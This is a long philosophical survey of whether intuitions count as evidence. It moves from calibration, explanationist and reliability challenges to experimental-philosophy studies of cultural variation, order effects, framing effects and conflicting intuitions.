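Reflective equilibrium looks respectable, in the view of Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, because it is the ordinary method of science under another name. Scientists also adjust theories to fit data, and sometimes dismiss data that won't fit. But they have checked their instruments. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response, Cummins says, was to point it at things whose size, shape and colour people already knew. He calls this calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that follows:

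1. We are justified in believing what we get from a source only if we have independent justification for thinking that the source is reliable.
2. We have no independent justification for thinking that intuitions are reliable.
3. Therefore, we are not justified in believing the contents of our intuitions.

Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, explains why Cummins thinks we can't meet the demand. To test people's intuitions about knowledge, we would need a list of correct answers. We can't take the list from the intuitions we are testing, or from experts' intuitions, which nobody has tested either. Testing people on cases where everyone already agrees would be pointless. We could use a finished theory of knowledge accepted for other reasons, such as its simplicity, but that theory would already give us the answer about Smith. Cummins concludes that philosophical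 intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

The usual reply is that nothing could meet this demand. If a source justifies nothing until we have checked it against another, no source can be the first. An optician tests a patient's eyes by comparing her answers with the chart, but the optician has to see the chart, and somebody would have to check the optician's eyes too. At some point we have to trust eyes that nobody has tested. Even Galileo's friends had to rely on their own eyes to see the towers on which they tried out the telescope.

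Brian Weatherson points out, however, that we have several senses and can check sight against touch, whereas it is hard to see how we could divide intuitions into kinds that check each other. Irikefe answers that this would be like checking one untested thermometer against another. But it would be a strange coincidence for a mercury thermometer and an electrical one to agree day after day if both were badly wrong. Avner Baz, a critic of the method of cases, also notes that people who misperceive are liable to bump their heads, whereas someone who misjudges a Gettier story only disagrees with the philosophical consensus.

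Perception has a great deal of support that intuition mostly lacks, so it is reasonable to trust perception more. But we had to use our eyes and memories to gather that support, for example to notice that two thermometers agreed or that a doorframe was lower than it looked. We couldn't have gathered it if we had refused to trust any source until it had support. An unchecked source can therefore justify a belief, though perhaps less strongly than a checked one.

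Calibration also does not need to be complete. Edouard Machery notes that people had checked the telescope only against things on earth, not against lunar mountains, and that opponents such as Martin Horky used this to attack it. Astronomers had to infer from how well it showed towers that it could be trusted about the moon. According to Jonathan Weinberg and four colleagues, this kind of inference requires some cases where we can check the instrument, and a theory of the instrument that gives us reason to expect it to work in others. In *Intuition & Calibration* they argue that philosophers currently have no good way to do this for intuitions, but might find one. Our judgments about everyday cases are a good place to start, but we have no theory that gives us reason to trust intuitions about philosophers' cases as well. We have some idea why clear or expert intuitions should be trustworthy,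 but too little independent confirmation that they are.

Irikefe thinks the missing theory already exists. Williamson and Nagel hold that we judge Smith with the same ability we use to tell whether a neighbour knows about her flat tyre. If so, the ability should work in any imagined case that could easily happen in a world like ours, which Irikefe calls mundane. Winning the lottery is unlikely but mundane, since only a few numbered balls would have to fall differently. A stopped watch that happens to show the right time is also mundane, but people splitting in two like amoebas is not. He adds that being mundane is only a rough guide, and that we must ultimately settle any particular case by experiment.

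This is the most promising answer to Cummins, but our judgments about everyday cases are less secure than they look. We can check whether a bus driver is right about the way to the hospital by seeing whether she gets there, but we can't check in the same way whether she *knows* the way. Gettier's cases depend on the difference between being right and knowing.

### Explaining the judgment without the fact

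Gilbert Harman's argument in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) is about why we have intuitions. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and judges that a proton has gone by. The best explanation of her judgment includes a proton. Suppose she then sees children setting fire to a cat and judges that this is wrong. Harman says that her upbringing and the moral principles she tacitly accepts fully explain this judgment, whether or not the act is wrong. He thinks the same about our judgment that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five.

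Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Apart from claims about which judgments she makes, a person is justified in believing only what belongs to the best explanation of her making them.
2. Moral claims don't belong to the best explanation of anyone's judgments.
3. Therefore, nobody is justified in believing any moral claim.

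Alvin Goldman raised similar doubts about metaphysics. He suggested, for example, that the heap principle seems true because our minds prefer categories with only two values, such as "heap" and "not a heap", and tend to put things that differ only slightly into the same one. If that is the whole explanation, facts about heaps play no part in why the principle seems true. Pust points out that the argument also applies to epistemology. Goldman thinks we store a mental list of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and we could use that list to explain why we call a belief unjustified without mentioning any fact about justification.

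Nicholas Sturgeon replied that the wrongness does help to explain the woman's judgment. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, he said, they would have been doing something quite different, such as stroking the cat, and she would not have judged that they were doing wrong. Pust objects that her judgment is about *that* act, setting fire to a cat for fun. It is impossible for that very act not to be wrong, and on the standard theory of "if" sentences, anything would be true if something impossible were the case. The objection is even stronger for the surgeon, since the story specifies everything he does. Even if Sturgeon's reply worked, it would not help with judgments about heaps or knowledge.

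Pust instead attacks the principle that we are justified in believing only what helps to explain our judgments. He can find only two ways to argue for it. One is that it seems true, but to many people it doesn't. The other is that it fits our judgments about which beliefs are justified, but it fits them only for beliefs about physical things. We are at least as sure that torturing for fun is wrong as we are that a proton has gone by. Either way, Harman's supporter would also be using intuitions as evidence for a principle which implies that they aren't evidence.

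Pust then applies the principle to itself. The principle is a claim about which beliefs are justified, and its truth doesn't help explain why anyone judges anything. So if it is true, nobody is justified in believing it. Someone who accepts it therefore can't reasonably offer it as a reason to give up our moral beliefs, though this doesn't prove that the principle is false.

Goldman told Pust that he didn't accept the principle. He had tentatively proposed only that if we can fully explain an intuition without the fact it is about, there is a presumption against the intuition. More recent critics of moral intuition likewise argue that such explanations defeat a justification we initially had. Even this seems too strong. An engineer can explain why a pocket calculator displays 12 when we press 7, + and 5 by describing its circuits, without mentioning numbers. The display is still excellent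 evidence that 7 + 5 = 12, because somebody designed the circuits to match the arithmetic. The important question, then, is whether anything has matched our intuitions to the facts.

### How our intuitions could match the facts

Paul Benacerraf raised this question about mathematics in 1973. If numbers are outside space and time, they can't affect us, and Benacerraf thought we know something only if we are in causal contact with whatever makes it true. Few philosophers now accept a causal theory of knowledge. Hartry Field therefore restated the challenge in 1989 without it. His version begins with the fact that mathematicians' beliefs are supposed to match the mathematical facts very well. If it seems impossible in principle to explain such a match, that gives us a reason to doubt the beliefs, whatever reasons we had for them before. Applied to intuition, the argument is:

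1. If we have good reason to think that nothing explains why our intuitions are reliable, we are not justified in relying on them.
2. We do have good reason to think that nothing explains it.
3. Therefore, we are not justified in relying on them.

This argument is better than Cummins's because it doesn't require us to check a source before we use it. It also doesn't threaten perception, because we can explain much of how light and eyes produce accurate beliefs about apples. Defenders of intuition need to explain how intuition produces accurate beliefs, or show that there may be such an explanation.

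One proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Pust and Thomas Grundmann, is that we need only explain why we have the intuitions we do. Truths such as 7 + 5 = 12 could not have been false, so once we know why we believe them, there is no further question about why our beliefs are true. But our beliefs could still be true by luck. Suppose a faulty printer produces a list of a hundred large numbers at random, they all happen to be prime, and a man memorises the list. None of the numbers could have failed to be prime, and we know why he believes they are prime, but it is still a coincidence that he is right.

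According to Mark Balaguer, every mathematical object that could possibly exist does exist, so any consistent mathematical theory is true of some of them and mathematicians can hardly go wrong. Bengson reports that Field himself came to find this answer satisfactory. But it doesn't carry over to ethics, because if every consistent moral theory were true of something, the utilitarian's view of the surgeon would be as correct as Thomson's.

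Some philosophers appeal to evolution to explain how our moral intuitions could match the truth. Creatures who thought survival was good would have left more descendants, which would explain why we think so too. If survival really is good, evolution has pushed us towards the truth without any contact with moral facts. But this explanation works only if we may assume that survival is good, and if we know that, we know it by intuition. Others say that anyone who possesses a concept must have mostly correct intuitions about it. This would explain why our intuitions match the truth, but it leaves open how well we possess the concepts.

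The challenge is least serious for Gettier's case. We have all spent our lives among people who know some things and not others, and have had to work out which things they know. If the verdict on Smith comes from that practice, its reliability is no more mysterious than that of a mechanic's judgment. The reliability of intuitions in ethics and the more abstract parts of metaphysics remains unexplained. Still, people trusted their eyes for thousands of years before anyone understood how they worked, and the lack of an explanation today is not a good reason to think that there is none. Bengson says that nobody has shown, without begging the question, that an explanation is impossible.

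### The sceptic's own evidence

Pust's complaint that Harman's supporters rely on what they reject descends from George Bealer's *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992). Bealer criticizes the view that a person's only evidence is their experiences or observations, arguing that it defeats itself in three ways.

Before they can build a theory of evidence, empiricists must decide which things are observations, explanations or justified beliefs, and they do so by considering examples and seeing what strikes them as right. If these intuitions are worthless, so is the theory built on them. Empiricists also need a reason to exclude intuitions, since we ordinarily count them as evidence. *The Incoherence of Empiricism* illustrates this practice with the counterexamples to the traditional theory of knowledge. Someone who accepted what he saw but refused to accept anything he heard would owe us an explanation,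 and an empiricist who can appeal only to observation will struggle to give one for rejecting intuitions. Some empiricists think that we are justified in believing only what belongs to natural science. Words such as "justified" don't belong to natural science, so by their own standard these empiricists aren't justified in believing that intuitions fail to justify.

The argument about words works only against people who hold that very strict view of science. The argument about starting points is weaker than it looks, because a starting point can be rough, as it is for Kornblith's geologists. But an empiricist who rejects all intuitions has no good answer when Bealer asks for a reason to reject them.

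A sceptic might answer by relying on intuitions only for the sake of argument, as a lawyer can show that a witness contradicts himself without believing his testimony. The sceptic would argue that if intuitions are evidence, then they support a principle which implies that they aren't. This form of argument is legitimate, but it needs a principle that the defenders of intuitions themselves find intuitive, and Pust denies that Harman's is one. Even if it were, defenders also find it intuitive that many of their moral and logical beliefs are justified, and could reasonably give up the principle instead. A sceptic who succeeded would also be left with no way to show that observation justifies belief.

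### Whether intuition can vouch for itself

Bealer's opponents may need intuitions, but that doesn't show that intuitions are trustworthy. The positive defence is that intuitions themselves support the claim that they are evidence. For example, when we consider someone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 simply because it seems obvious, we have the intuition that this belief is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that no other source of evidence can support itself in this way. We can see apples, but we can't see that seeing an apple justifies believing that it is there. So we need intuition to support the claim that perception is evidence.

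Using intuitions to defend intuitions is circular. The appeal to phenomenal conservatism is circular too, since philosophers accept that principle because it fits their intuitions about which beliefs are justified. A fortune-teller can't show that her crystal ball is reliable by consulting it. One reply, from the encyclopedia, is that if circular defenses are never acceptable, we can't defend perception or memory either, and if they are sometimes acceptable, critics have yet to explain why they are unacceptable here.

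Circularity makes a test of a source worthless only if the source would pass whether or not it was reliable. Suppose a man wonders whether his memory is failing. Asking himself whether he remembers it being good won't help, because he might remember it as good even if it is failing. But he can write down a list, try to recall it an hour later, and compare. This test is also circular, since he has to remember which list is which and what he is testing, but his memory could still fail it.

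By this standard, the intuition that intuitions are evidence provides very little support by itself. People who trusted a useless faculty would probably find it obvious that it was trustworthy. But intuitions have also been put to tests they could fail, and some have failed. Russell refuted the principle about sets by relying on other things that seem obvious, such as that nothing both is and isn't a member of itself. Thousands of years of such tests have found no contradiction in elementary arithmetic. The tests are much less demanding in ethics, where people with quite different intuitions could each be consistent.

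Philosophers can at most use these circular defences to reassure themselves that they are not relying on something that fails by its own standards. If intuitions justify beliefs without support, a child who sees that two and two make four is already justified and doesn't need a circular argument. If they don't, a circular argument won't justify her belief.

### Doubting some intuitions and not others

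Most critics don't need to reject every intuition. They can appeal to the more modest principle that we should stop relying on a source when we have an unanswered reason to think it unreliable. This doesn't require us to prove that our eyesight is reliable before we trust it. Almost everybody accepts the principle, including defenders of intuition, who treat such a reason as a defeater.

The paradoxes don't provide a reason of this kind against intuition in general, because most of a person's intuitions conflict with nothing. Other sources don't provide one either, because they don't overlap with intuition and so can't confirm or refute it. We can't look and see whether Smith knows, for example. The most likely evidence against intuition is therefore conflict among intuitions, either between people or in one person on different occasions, and critics have used surveys to look for it.

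Pust allows that a selective scepticism could succeed, provided it doesn't rest on claims that count equally against our intuitions about justification. Critics can meet this condition. Suppose people's verdicts on whether a man survives splitting in two turned out to depend on which story they heard first. To conclude that those verdicts are untrustworthy, a critic has to assume that a good guide to survival wouldn't depend on the order of the stories. That assumption may itself be an intuition, but it is about something simple and familiar, and nobody has given us a reason to doubt it.

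Greve (2018), in *Skill and Scepticism*, accepts a moderate scepticism on which intuition has little or no value as evidence about the really interesting questions, but he thinks people can still learn to judge well. In the café wall illusion, straight rows of tiles look tilted. Someone who suspects a trick may compare each line with the next and correctly conclude that they are parallel, though they still look tilted. Greve calls the ability to spot such misleading appearances "sceptical skill", and a philosopher who had it could be reliable even if many of her intuitions were false.

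A critic can distrust judgments about people who split in two and still make judgments about evidence. But the criticism can't extend to *all* our judgments about what people know and are justified in believing, because the claim that those judgments are unjustified is itself one of them.

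## What studies of variation and instability show

Critics who distrust only some intuitions need evidence against those in particular. Since 2001, experimental philosophers have looked for such evidence by giving the same stories to many people and comparing their answers. Whether Smith knows about the coins can't depend on where a reader grew up or which story the reader heard a minute earlier. If readers' verdicts do depend on such things, they are partly responses to factors irrelevant to whether Smith knows.

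### Bob, Jill and the stolen Buick

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich started the debate with a study in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). They asked students at Rutgers University in New Jersey about Bob, whose friend Jill had long owned a Buick. Bob therefore assumed that she drove an American car. She still did, but her Buick had been stolen and she had replaced it with a Pontiac. Bob did not know about the theft or the new car. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

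Of 66 students of European descent, 49 agreed with philosophers that Bob only believes it. But 13 of the 23 students of East Asian descent said that he really knows it, and so did 14 of the 23 whose families came from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. Weinberg and colleagues had expected the East Asian result because psychologists had found that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes, and Bob's belief is very similar to ordinary knowledge except in how it came to be true.

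They also adapted Lehrer's story of Mr. Truetemp. In one version, a falling rock rewired a man's brain so that he could always tell the temperature, and students of East Asian descent were much more likely than Westerners to deny that he knew it. The difference disappeared in two other versions, one in which the elders of his community had sent scientists to do the rewiring and one in which a meteor had changed everyone on his island in the same way.

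These groups were so small that if two of the 23 East Asian students had answered differently about Bob, the majority would have gone the other way. Kim and Yuan repeated the study of Bob's case with 140 people in 2015 and found no cultural difference. Hamid Seyedsayamdost also found none that year. John Turri found that Indian participants shared the philosophers' verdict when he told them a Gettier story in stages. *Gettier Across Cultures*, by a team that included Stich himself, found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States deny knowledge in Gettier cases, at least when researchers ask the question in certain ways.

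Nagel (2012) notes in *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions* that Eastern as well as Western philosophers have used the method of cases for centuries. Dharmottara, writing in eighth-century India, imagined a thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water and, on reaching the place, happens to find water hidden under a rock. Dharmottara thought that the traveller had not known there was water there. One philosopher's verdict doesn't show how common it was, but it suggests that the intuition is not just a product of twentieth-century American education.

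Some cultural differences may be real. Weinberg and colleagues also asked about a man at the zoo who correctly takes an animal for a zebra but couldn't have told it from a cleverly painted mule. Indian and Western students differed about whether he knows it is a zebra. Seyedsayamdost did not find this difference, but a later study of 415 people found one between Western and Indian participants. There is now little reason, though, to think that culture changes people's verdicts on Gettier's own kind of case.

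### Gödel and Schmidt

The other famous study concerned the description theory of names, the target of Kripke's Feynman case. In Kripke's best-known example against the theory, all John has heard about Gödel is that he proved a certain theorem. In fact a man called Schmidt proved it, and Gödel stole the manuscript. The theory implies that John is talking about Schmidt when he says "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that John is talking about Gödel, because his use of the name goes back through a chain of speakers to Gödel himself. Nearly all philosophers agreed, including most of Kripke's opponents.

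In *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues gave two stories of this kind to 31 Western students at Rutgers and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all in English. They awarded a point for each answer that agreed with Kripke. The Western students averaged 1.13 points out of 2 and the Chinese students 0.63. On two other stories, in which nobody fits the description, the groups scored about the same.

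Critics complained that the question "who is John talking about?" is ambiguous, because it could refer to either the person John has in mind or the person the name he uses stands for. *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions* reports new studies that were designed to meet such objections and still found differences in intuitions between and within cultures.

Answers differed much more within cultures than between them. Noah van Dongen and colleagues pooled the follow-up studies, and Knobe (2021) reanalysed their data in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*. Across all the stories, 56 per cent of Western answers agreed with Kripke, against 45 per cent of Asian answers. For some stories, Asian answers agreed with him more often than Western ones.

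The nearly even split within each culture matters more than the eleven-point gap between them. If John is talking about Gödel, then more than four in ten Western participants got a basic question about their own language wrong. The split was already visible in 2004, when Western students averaged only a little over half marks.

### Counting the differences

Knobe thinks this pattern is common. In one study, people from many countries read about a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything that happens, and said whether anyone there could have free will. Overall, 47 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no, and the split was much the same in every region of the world. Toni Adleberg and colleagues tested 14 cases in which philosophers had suspected that men and women differ. They found a difference in only one, a case about a brain kept alive in a vat.

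Knobe had expected large differences and admits he cannot explain their absence. He accepts that personality and thinking style make more difference than culture or gender. For example, 42 per cent of those who scored lowest on a test of reflectiveness said that nobody in the determined universe could have free will, compared with 63 per cent of those who scored highest.

In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2021), Stich and Machery accused Knobe of cherry-picking the 30 studies he had cited in an earlier paper. In a couple of afternoons, with help from colleagues, they listed 100 studies that report demographic differences, with a total sample of more than 40 million people. They also pointed out that the well-known failures to replicate concern studies from only two papers, and that nobody had tried to replicate the studies Knobe cited as evidence that cultures agree.

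Their last point is fair, but the list is weaker than its length suggests. Of the 40 million, 39.6 million come from a single online game about what driverless cars should do in a crash, and that figure counts players' decisions, not players. Without the three largest studies, the total is about 93,000. The list includes personality and thinking style as demographic differences, though Knobe never denied that these matter. Kim and Yuan's paper is on the list because of a footnote, even though its title says there are no cross-cultural differences in Bob's case. The list also doesn't give the sizes of the differences, which matter because a big enough study can detect a trivial one.

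Stich and Machery have a better case about ethics than about knowledge. They cite a survey of 3,000 people in which Chinese and Western respondents answered trolley dilemmas differently, and an analysis of about 6,100 people which found that men are more willing than women to sacrifice one person to save several. Knobe accepts the second finding.

Even if people in different cultures mostly share the same intuitions, philosophers sometimes disagree with them. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman gave a Gettier case to 950 professors and 224 other people, and a case about sceptical doubt to 835 academics and 112 others. Both times, the philosophers' verdicts differed greatly from everyone else's, including those of professors in other subjects. David Rose and colleagues tested whether 3,530 people in 19 countries would say that someone needs better evidence to know something when more is at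 stake. Many leading philosophers think so, but the participants' answers hardly depended on the stakes.

### Order, disgust and wording

Other experimenters kept the people and the case the same and changed something irrelevant. In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg asked students to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Truetemp knows the temperature. Students agreed less if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge, and more if they had just read about a clear case of ignorance. A contrast effect is an appealing explanation, since a grey card also looks darker beside a white one.

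The statistical evidence was weak, however. Two of the three main results barely reached the usual standard of significance, and the third narrowly missed it. Adrian Ziółkowski repeated the experiment three times, once in Polish, and found no effect of order. Another repeat with 1,626 people also found none. Answers still ranged across the whole scale, and many people said they were uncertain, but the spread of answers was the same whichever story came first.

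Before these replications, Jennifer Wright (2010) found that the order of cases changed people's verdicts on Truetemp and one other disputed case, but not on clear cases, and that people felt more confident about the clear ones. She suggested that philosophers could use confidence to identify stable intuitions. This is a sensible proposal, but it is now unclear how much of the instability she found really exists. Confidence would also indicate only whether a verdict will last, not whether it is true.

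The evidence that disgust affects moral judgment has also weakened. Experimenters had people sit at filthy desks or listen to recordings of vomiting, and some reported that this made their moral judgments harsher. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 51 such studies, with 5,102 participants, and found a small effect that disappeared when they allowed for journals' preference for publishing positive results. One study of 57 people found that a bitter drink made moral judgments much harsher, but a replication with 1,137 people found no such effect.

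Some effects have survived. People who first consider pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley are then more likely to say it is wrong to turn a trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. But considering the side track first has little or no effect on verdicts about the bridge. Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann think the bridge case makes people attend to the one who dies, and that people carry this focus over to the side-track case, where they would normally attend to the five. They correctly predicted that a similar dilemma, in which pushing three people clear of the trolley kills one other person, would show no such effect. So the order effect seems confined to a narrow range of cases.

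The wording of a case can also change verdicts. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same option read "400 people will die", only 22 per cent chose it. The choice of at least half the participants must therefore have depended on the wording.

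Most effects of wording are much smaller. Kelsey McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments on moral judgment with nearly 50,000 participants. After allowing for publication bias, the average effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation. With an effect that size, a random person given the harsher wording would give a harsher verdict than a random person given the other wording about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference. Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2016) estimated that, in the studies that critics of moral intuition cite most often, about four in five people would have given the same verdict under either wording.

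Her figure may be too generous. Surveys of this kind compare groups, so if the wording moves one person from yes to no and another from no to yes, the two changes cancel out. But the figure shows why Sinnott-Armstrong, who uses framing effects to argue against moral intuitions, needs more than the fact that such effects exist, since a source that is wrong one time in ten is much better than guessing.

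### Whether training helps

Many philosophers reply that surveys of untrained people don't matter. Physicists don't test theories by surveying the public, and Ludwig and Williamson both think that philosophical training can make people better at judging cases. If they are right, irrelevant factors should affect philosophers' judgments less than other people's.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested the prediction in 2012. They presented moral cases in different orders to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, to other academics, and to members of the public. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. This is a serious problem for the method of cases, because a principle can't serve as an independent check on the examples if their order influenced the choice of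 the principle.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers again, using trolley cases and a version of the disease problem. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. The delay did not reduce the effects of order and framing. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were just as susceptible to these effects, and so were those who said they were experts on the issue.

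Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists were affected by some of the biases, but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases. This is the most favourable result so far for the defence from expertise, but Horvath and Wiegmann don't think it is strong enough to support that defence.

None of this shows that philosophers lack expertise. An optical illusion may fool a chess master as easily as anyone else, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman mostly tested moral cases that were already known to produce such effects. Philosophers may be more stable than other people when they judge whether someone knows something. But in ethics, they can't reasonably assume that training has protected them from these effects, and they can't find out by asking themselves whether their opinions feel settled.

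### The argument from variation

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery turns findings like these into an argument against the method of cases. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People's verdicts on many philosophical cases depend on factors that have nothing to do with the truth, such as the reader's background and the order or wording of the stories.
2. Verdicts that depend heavily on such factors are unreliable.
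3. The cases that nobody has tested resemble the tested ones, since philosophers build both by separating features that normally go together.
4. We should not rely on verdicts when we have reason to think them unreliable.
5. Therefore, philosophers should not rely on their verdicts about most philosophical cases.

The fourth premise is the modest principle that almost everybody accepts. The argument does not challenge judgments about simple, everyday cases, which helps Machery avoid the charge that he must use the kind of judgment he condemns. He also argues that people who are equally well placed to judge a case should suspend judgment if they disagree about it, and that if different groups have different concepts of knowledge, it is parochial to analyse only our own.

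The first two premises are weaker now than when he wrote. The word "heavily" matters because a smaller effect of wording may not be reason enough to stop relying on intuitions. If wording determines the verdicts of one person in five, and the two wordings are equally common, those people give a false verdict half the time, so at least one verdict in ten is false overall. That is a reason for care, but most of us would keep using a source with that record.

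Machery would have a stronger argument if he started from disagreement within cultures. If the question about Gödel has one right answer, at least 44 per cent of Western answers to it are false, and this would be so even if every culture answered in the same proportions. By the same reasoning, about half of the answers on free will must be false. Stability doesn't help, because people who disagree can each give the same answer every time, and at most one of the conflicting answers can be right.

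The third premise is open to question too. Experimenters have mostly chosen cases they expected to divide people, so the tested cases may be worse than the rest. But philosophers often argue hardest over these same cases, and Machery may be right about them.

### Singing after midnight

All this assumes that when participants split evenly between yes and no, half have one intuition and half have the other. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, argues that on questions philosophers have long disputed, the same person usually has both.

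In one thought experiment, a town where loud parties keep people awake makes it illegal to make music at home after midnight if you live within 50 feet of another person. Late one night, a woman comes home to her apartment and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. She has gone against the rule's wording but not its purpose, and legal philosophers disagree about which matters. Knobe immediately felt both that she had broken the rule and that she hadn't.

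He thinks this happens because separate mental processes work on the same question. One compares what she did with the concrete features the rule mentions, and the other works out what the rule is for. Similarly, a biology professor who runs experiments only to support a dogma may seem to be a scientist in one sense but not in a deeper sense. If both processes finish, a person will have both intuitions but must still give the researcher one answer.

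Knobe calls the evidence for this "somewhat indirect and inconclusive". Brian Flanagan and colleagues gave each participant four cases in which the wording of a rule conflicted with its purpose. The great majority followed the wording in some cases and the purpose in others. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues found that more people followed the wording when they were offered money for giving the same answer as a stranger. The money gave people a reason to choose the answer they expected others to choose, but it presumably didn't change how the cases seemed to them.

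A few researchers have let people express opposing views on the same question. Oisín Deery and colleagues asked people to rate two sets of separate statements about free will. One statement said that deciding by your own values is enough to make you the ultimate source of your decisions, and another said that it is not. Most people agreed on the whole with both sets.

In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, an owner gradually replaces every plank of a ship, then builds a second ship from the old planks. When a large international study made people choose which ship was the original, most samples were divided, often with 60 to 70 per cent choosing the repaired ship. Vilius Dranseika added the option that it makes sense to call both ships the original, and most of his participants chose it.

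Each of these results has other possible explanations. A person who follows the wording of a rule about dogs and the purpose of a rule about cars may not have felt torn about either. Some people tend to agree with any statement they are given, which would explain why those who agreed more with one view of free will also agreed more with its opposite. And someone can think it makes sense to call both ships the original even if it doesn't seem true to them that each one is. Still, Knobe's hypothesis explains all the results, and it fits what many people notice when they first consider such questions.

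If Knobe is right, we can learn little about intuitions from survey percentages. Two groups could share the same pair of intuitions and differ only in how they choose between them, as he suspects men and women do about trolley problems. A philosopher who learns that 70 per cent of people reject her theory would then have no reason to think that their intuitions differ from hers, because they would have faced the same conflict and thought about it for only a few seconds.

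This doesn't make the intuitions more reliable. If everyone has both the intuition that the woman broke the rule and the intuition that she didn't, then half of these intuitions are false, unless both are true in different senses. That may be so in her case, since people tend to agree that she broke the rule in a narrow sense but didn't truly break it. It is harder to see how conflicting intuitions about free will could both be true.

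Knobe's hypothesis covers only long-disputed questions. Philosophers have mostly agreed about Gettier's cases, so the hypothesis gives no reason to think that Smith seems both to know and not to know.

### What each account of intuition can say

Those who think intuitions are conscious seemings have the simplest reply to the surveys. According to Bengson, experimenters have collected answers, which need not express intuitions. Someone who ticks "really knows" may be guessing, relying on a half-remembered principle, or trying to finish quickly. So the answers could vary widely even if the intuitions hardly vary.

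Knobe's hypothesis supports part of this objection, since it also distinguishes people's answers from their intuitions. But experimenters can ask how we know that philosophers' own verdicts express intuitions and not guesses or principles. The reply that philosophers can tell by introspection relies on the disputed claim that intuitions have a recognisable feel. And if surveys can't show that intuitions vary, they can't show that intuitions are stable either, so defenders can't consistently accept Knobe's first set of findings and dismiss Stich and Machery's.

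Conflicting intuitions are not a problem for Huemer's and Bengson's accounts, because contradictory claims can each seem true. But a person who has both intuitions has little reason to believe either unless one is stronger. Such conflicts are harder to explain on Lewis's account, because people can't easily hold contradictory opinions while thinking about both.

Philosophers who trace intuitions to conceptual competence say that the students' answers may have another source. Ernest Sosa argues that people fill in a story in different ways and so answer different questions. For example, a reader might assume that people who have driven a Buick for years usually replace it with another American car, and conclude that Bob has better grounds for his belief than the story mentions. Sosa also objects that the students did not have the option of answering that the story didn't tell them enough.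 Ludwig would add that answering from the concept alone takes practice.

Weinberg and colleagues anticipated one version of this objection, that some students might use "know" to mean only that someone feels certain. They included a story about Dave, who sometimes has a special feeling that a coin will land heads and is right about half the time. One day he has the feeling and the coin lands heads. Almost nobody in any group said that Dave had known it would. This answers the suggestion about certainty but not Sosa's, because Dave's story leaves readers nothing to fill in.

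If groups did use "know" for different concepts, competence theorists could say that each group was right about its own, but they would then face Machery's charge of parochialism. Weinberg and colleagues thought it preposterous that the standards of good reasoning should differ between rich and poor people. Most of the difference that competence theorists were trying to explain has disappeared in later studies, which makes this problem less pressing for them.

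The split over Gödel is a bigger difficulty, since it is hard to believe that nearly half of competent speakers don't know how names work. Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot (2018) found that when people were prompted to use the name in the story, instead of being asked who it referred to, they used it as Kripke's view predicts. A speaker may use names perfectly but be poor at describing what they refer to, just as someone can ride a bicycle well and give a bad account of how to steer it. This explanation preserves the claim that speakers are competent, but it is a problem for Ludwig and Sosa because it suggests that verdicts about cases are not the best evidence of that competence.

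In an earlier exchange, Machery, Mallon and colleagues replied to Devitt in *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?* that most of his criticisms missed their point. They were worried about philosophers who use a theory of reference based on intuitive verdicts as a premise in arguments about other subjects.

Philosophers such as Williamson, who think that intuitive judgments are ordinary judgments, should expect some variation and instability, because ordinary judgments have both. Witnesses to a car crash also disagree, but we still rely on witnesses. Williamson must still explain why philosophers' verdicts differ from other people's. He can say that training has improved philosophers' judgments, as studying Newton improves some people's intuitions about motion. Starmans and Friedman suggest instead that philosophers may be in an "echo chamber", in which people whose intuitions don't fit either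 change them or leave the field.

In physics, we can check whether training has improved people's intuitions or only made them agree by throwing a ball and seeing where it lands, but we have no such test of whether Bob knows. The best available evidence would show exactly what training changes. If philosophers and other people share the same conflicting intuitions, and philosophers have learned to choose between them for good reasons, the difference looks like skill. If some philosophers no longer have an intuition that everyone else has, the difference could be skill or habit. Hannikainen and Knobe have begun to collect this kind of evidence. In July, Bauer (2026), in *Survey*, posted their call for philosophers to answer questions about thought experiments, so that Hannikainen and Knobe could compare the answers with those of people outside the profession.
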